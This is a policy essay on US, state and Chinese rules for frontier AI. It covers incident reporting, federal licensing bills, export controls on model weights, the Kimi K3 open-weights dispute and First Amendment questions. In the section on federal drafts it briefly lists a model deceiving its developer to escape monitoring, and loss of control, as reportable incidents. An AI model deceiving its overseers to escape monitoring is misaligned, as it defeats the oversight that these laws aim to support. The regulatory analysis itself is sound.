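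Under California's law, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model in its own research for months before any customer sees it. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It requires no outside audit, so the state depends heavily on what companies choose to write down. Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

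New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, which meant dropping the ban. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted a law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

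### The June 2026 order on voluntary review

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 instead set up a voluntary government review of frontier models 30 days before release. The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before an irreversible release. The administration may have left them out because an American company that waited a month would be competing with Chinese companies that did not have to.

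By December several people in Washington no longer regarded the review as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It also reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, although Congress has passed no law requiring audits. Companies that have watched the government force Anthropic to cut off two hosted models have good reason to cooperate.

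A developer that skipped the review would break no statute, so this is not strictly licensing. But a company under this kind of pressure lacks the protections a licence applicant normally has, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Software companies in the 1990s wanted their products on the Commerce Department's list for much the same reason. Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, quotes Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, calling existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

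### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Trahan had been working on a statute with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 2 June, the same day as the president's order.

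The federal draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law. Private auditors called independent verification organisations would have checked developers. *A View from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that these audits would have come after training and given no federal agency a veto over release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The draft would have counted a theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, but not a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. In exchange for these duties, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026),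 which also reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little.

The sponsors reworked the first part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records as introduced on 23 July. The bill restored deception to the list of incidents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours.

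The July text gave each tier of company the duties of the tier below, plus further ones. Every frontier developer had to publish a report when deploying a model. Large developers also had to publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, had to retain a licensed verification organisation and give it access to their records at any time. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* counts roughly five companies in that tier.

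The verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A model with enormous expected benefits could therefore pass with a higher chance of disaster than one with modest benefits. The organisation would also rely a good deal on the developer for the forecasts of benefits and risk that the test requires.

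If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one, with renewal only on fresh evidence. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government had to justify the order, and then go to court, safeguards that the informal review lacked.

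### Three bills in December

Pressure for stronger legislation grew in the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that included a duty of care for developers, a power to block unsafe models, and another attempt to override state laws. By early December Congress had three more detailed proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service.

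Hashim and colleagues find the same outline in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise the testing of advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who does the testing and what a model must satisfy:

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
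| What it must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| When government can intervene | If the model is dangerous | At every release, and if the model is dangerous | Before release, if the risk looks unacceptable |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

Private verifiers let a small regulator cover several large companies, but they may come to depend on the firms they check. To prevent this, the July FRONTIER text required the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed proved unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the fault and the developer had ignored it. In his September newsletter, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff favoured independent monitors inside the companies. SAFE AI would send federal employees,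 who would not depend on the companies, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts.

SAFE AI also goes furthest in what it would regulate. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers would apply long before there were any weights to publish. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

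Most of the Act's duties would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by less than a year, models as capable as the best of December 2026 will probably be free to download before most of the Act applies.

### Whether publishing weights is deployment

Many of these duties begin when a company "deploys" a model or places it on the market, so how the law defines these terms determines whether a developer can avoid the duties by publishing the model's weights instead of running a service. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market.

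SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text define deployment in nearly the same words, as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Neither definition mentions weights, but people who download a model can do all of those things, while customers of a hosted service can rarely copy it. The FRONTIER text does mention weights in its definition of a "substantial modification", which includes releasing a model's weights if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that first offered a model as a service and later published its weights would owe a second report, before or at the moment of publication. That timing is right because the company's own filters are not included with the downloaded weights.

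The FRONTIER text also limits an excuse encryption exporters relied on, that the same thing was already available elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information the public can already get, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not easily defend its model by showing that a downloadable Chinese model gives the same answers.

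The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any action that gives people outside the company access to an advanced system, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as requiring approval before release, and in ordinary English publishing a model's weights is a release. The meaning of "release" matters less under SAFE AI, because evaluators would test a model before the developer used it even internally. This would remove the incentive to choose one form of release over another, at least for developers within the government's reach.

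### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that legislators regulate the few companies that do the most advanced AI work instead of trying to define dangerous models. Ball is a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. The rules would apply to companies that meet a threshold such as yearly spending on AI research, perhaps a billion dollars, and the duties would cover how a company operates as a whole.

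Supporters of regulating companies argue against rules on models mainly because training compute has become a poor guide to ability, now that so much of a model's performance comes from work done after the main training run. Rules on models also focus attention on release, but some of the worst dangers arise earlier, when an employee steals weights or trade secrets, or when the company uses an unreleased model to run its own research. Rules on uses come too late for those dangers, and they can burden thousands of ordinary businesses that had no part in creating them. Regulators already oversee banks and insurers as institutions, examining their controls and reserves as well as their products.

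The proposal suits closed models, which one firm usually controls from training to service, but it suits the international market less well. DeepSeek and Moonshot may spend enough to qualify, but American inspectors cannot inspect their offices. A lower-spending American developer could also publish a dangerous model before reaching the spending threshold, and the proposal would not cover that model. The better defence of the proposal is that it addresses dangers inside the largest companies, which no rule on published files can reach. Other rules would have to cover the rest. Later bills borrow parts of the proposal. FRONTIER's July tiers depended on spending, but only for companies that had already trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

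### Federal law for development, state law for use

Several of these proposals would also divide regulation between the federal government and the states. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a single federal baseline for developing frontier models, with the states largely keeping their authority over deployment and consumer uses. Ball's draft statute would similarly keep state rules on uses, along with consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law. Ball's case for national rules is that conflicting state requirements on the design, training, evaluation or release of a model are especially hard on startups and open-source developers. A company can change a hosted service's filters from one state to the next, but it cannot easily train separate weights for California and Texas.

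Rules on training are harder to separate from rules on use when one company both trains a model and runs it. If a state requires a chatbot to refuse certain requests from children, the company might comply by changing a filter or by retraining the model, and only the filter change is plainly a matter of use. Ball's draft helps by treating publishing weights and running a hosted service as separate activities, and it puts publishing on the federal side. The July FRONTIER text was narrower. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but kept their power over deployers and users. A state ban on publishing certain weights doesn't fit clearly into either group, so a court would probably have had to decide whether the text blocked it.

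Supporters of state laws argue that a weak federal law would stop states from passing stronger ones, possibly for years. This argument had gained support by December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, a Republican, welcomes the room it leaves for Utah to set its own safeguards. If Congress adopted this approach, developers would have to meet state rules as well as federal ones, and because each developer trains one set of weights for everybody, the strictest state would in practice set the standard for the country.

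## Restrictions on releasing model weights

A developer can meet every testing and reporting duty in these laws and still publish its weights, after which neither the developer nor a regulator can get them back. The United States wrote one general export control on model weights, in January 2025, but dropped it before any company had to comply. In the summer of 2026 American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and that October China proposed export controls of its own.

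### The Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule rationed advanced chips among countries, but it also added an entry for model weights to the Commerce Control List, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of certain closed-weight models to any country. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a law firm's summary. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed places, which included Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. India, Israel,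 Poland and Singapore were not on the list.

Companies from the listed places had an exception. They could keep weights in most other countries without applying for a licence, provided that the data centre met security standards and was not in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The weights had to stay on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole file within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, reviewed API. For a closed model as large as Kimi K3, that speed would be:

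1.56 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 99,000 bytes per second

Ordinary home broadband is many times faster, so almost any useful connection would have had to go through the API.

The rule also applied to some weights made outside the United States. A company that trained a closed model abroad on controlled American chips needed an American licence to send the weights, or those of any fine-tuned version, to another country. An Emirati company could therefore have needed an American licence to sell the weights of its own model to a customer in Brazil.

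### Published weights and the moving line

The Diffusion Rule did not control published weights, because it kept the exclusion for published material that the 1996 rules had withdrawn for encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, explained its reason when it issued the rule. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the bureau as judging that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks".

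A company that wanted to give its model weights to a bank in Brazil needed a licence it would probably not get, but it could publish the same weights online without a licence, and anyone, including the Chinese military, could then download them. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence application. The exemption for published weights mattered more for developers that wanted to publish anyway, such as Meta.

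A note to the entry also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks. This made no difference in January 2025, because Meta's Llama 3.1, probably the most heavily trained open model at the time, had used only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which was below the control's threshold of 10²⁶. If a developer then published a model as good as one that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁶, and a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence.

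The publisher could be from any country. If the rule had still applied in July 2026, the release of K3 by Moonshot, a Chinese company, would have exempted most closed American models from the US export control, leaving perhaps a handful covered. The principle is still sensible, because stopping an American firm from selling a weaker model than its customer can download protects nobody. The State Department's encryption controls had no such rule.

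The note would have been hard to apply, though. The number of operations needed to match a given model depends on the training method and falls as methods improve. A company unsure whether its model was covered could ask BIS for a ruling.

### What the control could stop

The Diffusion Rule would have worked best against known companies transferring copies of weights they still controlled. An American laboratory could not have put its best weights in a data centre owned by a Gulf state's technology company, or sold a copy to a foreign government, without officials finding out and probably refusing permission. Cloud companies would also have had to watch for foreign customers who trained a large model on American machines and then moved the weights abroad. Both kinds of company have offices and contracts, and a fine or a lost licence would hurt them.

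The rule did not restrict hosted access. Under its guidelines for approved data centres, operators could run a model for users through an API, and this would be prohibited only if the government imposed the same limits on computers inside the United States. A foreign user could therefore get the model's answers without receiving its weights. The storage standards would have made theft harder in foreign data centres, but the licence requirement itself would not have stopped a thief. The control also could not restrict laboratories that trained their models on Chinese chips or published their weights.

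Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and calls the Diffusion Rule's weight controls largely symbolic. That is fair for the spread of open models, but it understates the rule's effect on closed ones. The rule would have kept a closed model's weights in fewer hands while that model remained well ahead of every open one. This restriction would in effect have been temporary, lapsing by itself as open models caught up.

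The rule was abandoned before anyone could see how well it worked. BIS had given exporters 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Officials argued that the rule would burden American companies and insult the many friendly countries left off the list. Their argument was mostly about chips, but the decision also covered the control on weights. Commerce kept the power to require an individual company to get a licence by sending it a private letter, and used that power against Anthropic in June 2026.

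### Kimi K3 and the July dispute

The Diffusion Rule was intended to keep American weights from leaving the country, but by July 2026 some officials wanted to keep Chinese weights out. The Commerce Department had considered doing so in 2025 by adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. The government halted the plan (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

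Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the idea of restricting the release of model weights. Within days, parts of the administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy argument into one news cycle. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against foreign companies that stole from American companies by distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

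Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the wrongs the government alleges are fraudulent use of an American API and chip smuggling. Neither involves publishing weights. A laboratory could do both and keep its model private, or publish a model it had trained honestly. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick also doubted the accusation. Several people he consulted could not see how Moonshot had distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5, which had been available only briefly.

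Nvidia organised a letter against restrictions, which 77 organisations signed on 24 July and Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The absence of OpenAI and Google drew attention, and both signed within days. The list eventually passed 200 signatories. They argued that open models let small firms build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

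The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It responds that closed models can also fail or leak, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. That is a good argument for having both kinds of model, but a weaker one for publishing every model regardless of its capabilities, because a provider can repair a hosted model after a failure. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and the hosting companies that signed sell access to open models.

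Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights as a category, and he described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He asked instead for controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He was most worried about biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

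Masnick's title ends with his complaint, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Chinese laboratories do depend on chips, and distillation is a common way to improve a smaller model. But a compulsory test before release is different from a ban, because developers can release a model that passes. The practical difference depends on the pass mark. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, an evaluator should test it without them, and it could then fail where an equally capable hosted model passed. Amodei's proposal could therefore stop the publication of the most capable American models, but not Moonshot's unless the Chinese government agreed to the same tests.

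The Next Web noticed an inconsistency. When the government cut off two of Anthropic's models in June, the company protested that the same abilities were widely available from other models. The letter's signatories made much the same argument in July, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who obey it. The comparison holds for how well a restriction works but not for the consequences of a mistake by officials, because the government could let Anthropic switch its models back on, while nobody could withdraw published weights.

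Another objection to open weights is economic. Dean Ball, who by July was working for OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", because a company has less reason to spend billions on a frontier model if a free one soon matches it. For someone who fears rapid progress, that would count in favour of open weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. Both arguments could be right, because American restrictions would do little to reduce competition from free Chinese models.

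### What a ban would have to prohibit

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. Lawmakers would have to choose whether to ban publishing, downloading, hosting or using the weights, each of which involves different people.

| Banned act | Whom American officials could reach | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
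| Publishing | American developers, and repositories such as Hugging Face, which is based in New York | Releases abroad, for example on Alibaba's repository ModelScope |
| Downloading | Large companies and universities with compliance staff | Private downloads from foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Hosting | American hosts, and foreign ones with American business | Foreign hosts, and private servers |
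| Using | Government agencies, their contractors, banks and other supervised firms | Private use, and products built on renamed or modified copies |

A ban on publishing weights is the easiest to enforce against American developers and has no direct effect on Moonshot. A ban on downloading them would apply when the file enters the country, but officials could rarely detect an individual who broke it. Senator Josh Hawley proposed one in January 2025, after DeepSeek's rise. His bill would have prohibited importing Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, which would probably have deterred companies far more than hobbyists.

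Rules on hosting work if a few large firms comply, since few people own machines that can run a model of K3's size. Rules on using a model work where an employer can check compliance. Several American states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025, and their IT departments could block it. A private company that fine-tunes a Chinese model and renames it would be much harder to catch.

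Existing law gives officials some of these powers. The Entity List is a poor tool for keeping models out of the United States, because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they receive from it. SiliconANGLE's report that a listing would effectively have banned American companies from using the models without a licence seems too strong. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans still download its models.

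The Commerce Department's power over technology from foreign adversaries suits the purpose better. In 2024 the department used it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or sending updates to Americans, though it did not penalise people who kept the program. A ban on a Chinese host's service could work the same way. But downloaded weights need no updates, so cutting off the supplier would not weaken copies already in use.

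Both that power and most sanctions rest on a statute that lets the president act in a national emergency. Congress amended the statute in 1988 so that the president could not use it to block trade in "information or informational materials", and judges relied on that amendment in 2020 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A court would have to decide whether model weights are informational material. A company fighting sanctions could also cite a 2024 decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash because nobody could change or control them, which made them nobody's property. Published weights resemble those programs, although Moonshot still claims rights in K3 through its licence.

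### A British offence that covers model files

A ban on possessing a file is easier to enforce when almost nobody has a lawful reason to own it. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI model made to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition covers programs and any "information in electronic form", so it includes weights and the small add-on files that specialise a general image model. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to the Lords.

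The offence covers only models made or adapted to create these images, so it excludes general image generators that a criminal could misuse. This protects ordinary developers, but it also means that the offence does not apply to someone who publishes a poorly protected general model. In November 2025 the government added a provision that lets approved organisations test whether models can create such images, because testers would otherwise risk breaking the law.

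British police already search suspects' computers for illegal images and can look for model files in the same search, so the offence can be useful even if they don't stop every download. A similar offence for models that help make biological weapons would be much harder to write, because a model would not have to be adapted for that purpose and the same model might help thousands of legitimate scientists.

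### China's undecided policy

American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but the Chinese government can. It has so far encouraged open release, partly because, as Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, open models help to offset a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. Publishing models has also won Chinese companies many foreign users, whom few of the companies could have served from their own data centres.

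China's open approach to AI came into question in July 2026, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). Yet President Xi Jinping promoted the open approach in a speech in Shanghai nine days later. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Cheung and Wang saw the outline of a policy forming that month, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones.

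On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concerned AI. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) found that the draft targeted the top-ranked models, so the threshold for control would move as models improve, as it did in the Diffusion Rule.

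AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft divides the ways of reaching a model:

| How foreigners get the technology | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| From open-source releases or papers already public | Outside the controls |
| Through new open-source exports | Simplified licensing |
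| From a restricted model installed on servers abroad | Covered |

Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft does not restrict hosted access, which suits Chinese companies that sell it. BIS let any developer publish new model weights without permission, but the draft's simplified licensing suggests that a Chinese developer would need at least a light form of approval before publishing a restricted model. The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. It named software that can write and modify malicious programs by itself as one danger it had in mind.

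Observers disagree about where this leads. Two weeks earlier, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) had predicted that the most powerful Chinese models would not stay freely downloadable. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is showing that it can cut off access to open models, but is not doing so. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from October, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models and considers what that would mean for AI sovereignty, many countries' wish to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier.

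Countries that build on Chinese weights would keep the versions they have but might not get newer ones. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules will show how much of the simplified licensing is a formality. If Beijing refuses licences for China's best models, it will do more to keep frontier weights off the internet than any American ban could. But it would be acting for its own reasons, and could allow a free release whenever that seemed useful.

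### Whether weights are speech

The Chinese ministry can require a licence for publication without a court considering whether weights are speech. An American agency that did the same would probably face a First Amendment lawsuit. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the legal status of weights is unclear, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A challenger would have to win three arguments: that publishing weights is expression, that the licence is a prior restraint or a similar burden on it, and that the government cannot justify the burden.

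**Expression.** Appeals judges in the Bernstein and Junger cases protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare that this reasoning does not give people a general right to distribute weights. Programmers don't write the trillions of numbers in a large model, and people can't learn ideas by reading them, since the numbers mainly serve to make a computer do something.

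Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, concluding that large language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression in order to produce more expression. The weakness in this claim is that courts protect speech because some person is speaking. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can give an opinion that its developer and its user both reject, so its output is hard to treat as a message from either. The same essay still accepts that some laws on weights could violate the First Amendment.

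Much may depend on who publishes the weights and why. A university group that releases weights with a paper so that others can check its findings is taking part in a scientific discussion, while a company that delivers a file to a paying customer is much closer to selling a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also examines the question as one of function versus expression.

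Courts have faced a similar problem with files for printing guns. In 2013 the State Department ordered the Texas company Defense Distributed to take its files off the internet, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to block the order while the case went on, without deciding whether the files were speech. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post online a file that is ready for a machine to turn into a gun, even if anyone can download it. This rule is an exception to the exclusion for published material, and Commerce could try to write a similar one for weights.

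New Jersey went further and made it a crime to distribute such files to people without a gun maker's licence. In 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, rejected Defense Distributed's challenge. It held that the First Amendment does not protect code simply for being code. Courts must consider what the particular code does and whether it communicates anything, and the company had not shown enough about its files. The ruling helps governments that want to control weights, since weights are even less readable than gun files, but a researcher with stronger evidence could still succeed.

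If a court accepts that publishing weights is expression, a rule that requires permission first would look like a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. The Diffusion Rule mostly avoided this problem because it exempted publication and controlled private transfers. The approval requirement in the proposed MONITOR Act would raise it.

Licensing of expression can still be lawful if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the government must decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a judge, and carry the burden of proof. The Bernstein majority objected to the encryption rules largely because they lacked such limits. This supports Vagle's advice. Deadlines and court review would burden the government little if weights turn out not to be speech, and could keep the licensing system from being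 struck down if they are. But they might make it harder to hold back a dangerous model while experts finish testing it, since a thorough evaluation can take longer than a court would allow.

The level of review depends on why the rule limits speech. If the rule limits speech because of its message, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. If the rule is aimed at what the speech does, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet and which the encryption controls passed in the Karn case. The Second Circuit also applied it in 2001, when it accepted that computer programs can be speech but upheld an order against posting one that unlocked DVDs.

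A rule based on a model's ability to help make a weapon would probably get intermediate scrutiny, whereas a rule against models that repeat Chinese propaganda would get strict scrutiny. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law raised a free-speech question, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about the data China could collect. That reasoning applies well to a ban on Moonshot's hosted service but poorly to a ban on K3's weights, because a copy running on an American company's own server need not send any data to China.

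Moonshot has no First Amendment rights when it acts abroad, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from overseas. An American university that wanted to download K3 could rely on that decision if a court agreed that weights carry ideas.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the Sixth Circuit's Junger ruling would require the government to prove that its rule reduces a real harm. Leakage would then be evidence, because a judge could reasonably ask what an American developer's licence achieves if anyone can download an equally capable model from a foreign site. The judge in the Karn case refused to consider that argument. If courts followed the Sixth Circuit instead, officials could most easily defend a licence requirement for a model well ahead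 of anything already published, and defending it would become harder as open models gained on that model.

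## Duties placed on hosted services and their operators

A government that cannot keep weights from spreading can still regulate the companies that run models for the public. These rules apply when a company offers a service to people in the country, whoever trained the model. Before launch, the company may have to test the service and file details of it with a regulator. Once the service is running, the company may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, block certain content, and direct people in crisis to help. If someone is harmed, a court may order the company to pay damages.

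### Who must file in China

China's rules for hosted services go furthest. Its filing system began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and shopping apps (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API (English text in AGORA, 2023).

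The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can run a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train a frontier model and use it internally for a year, without filing anything. The Measures do not mention weights, and they define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a generation service, which does not obviously include a laboratory that posts weights for download. They clearly cover Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, but they give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator, much less power over Kimi K3's published weights.

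An early draft of the Measures would have required a security assessment from every provider. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final version requires one only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The Measures do not define that phrase, but few popular chatbots could safely claim to be exempt, since users can ask them about politics. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that "every public-facing service" must pass the assessment, which is broader than the legal text.

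A company that must file has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that only calls a filed model through an API needs just a local registration. The app must show users which model it uses and the model's filing number, so an official who sees a harmful answer can trace it to the company behind the model.

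A company must finish this process, which officials call filing, before launch, so it works much like a licence. Beijing's officials have cut the average time to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The number of generative AI services filed or registered in China has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the early figures, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives those for 2025, and *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026) gives the latest.

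| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

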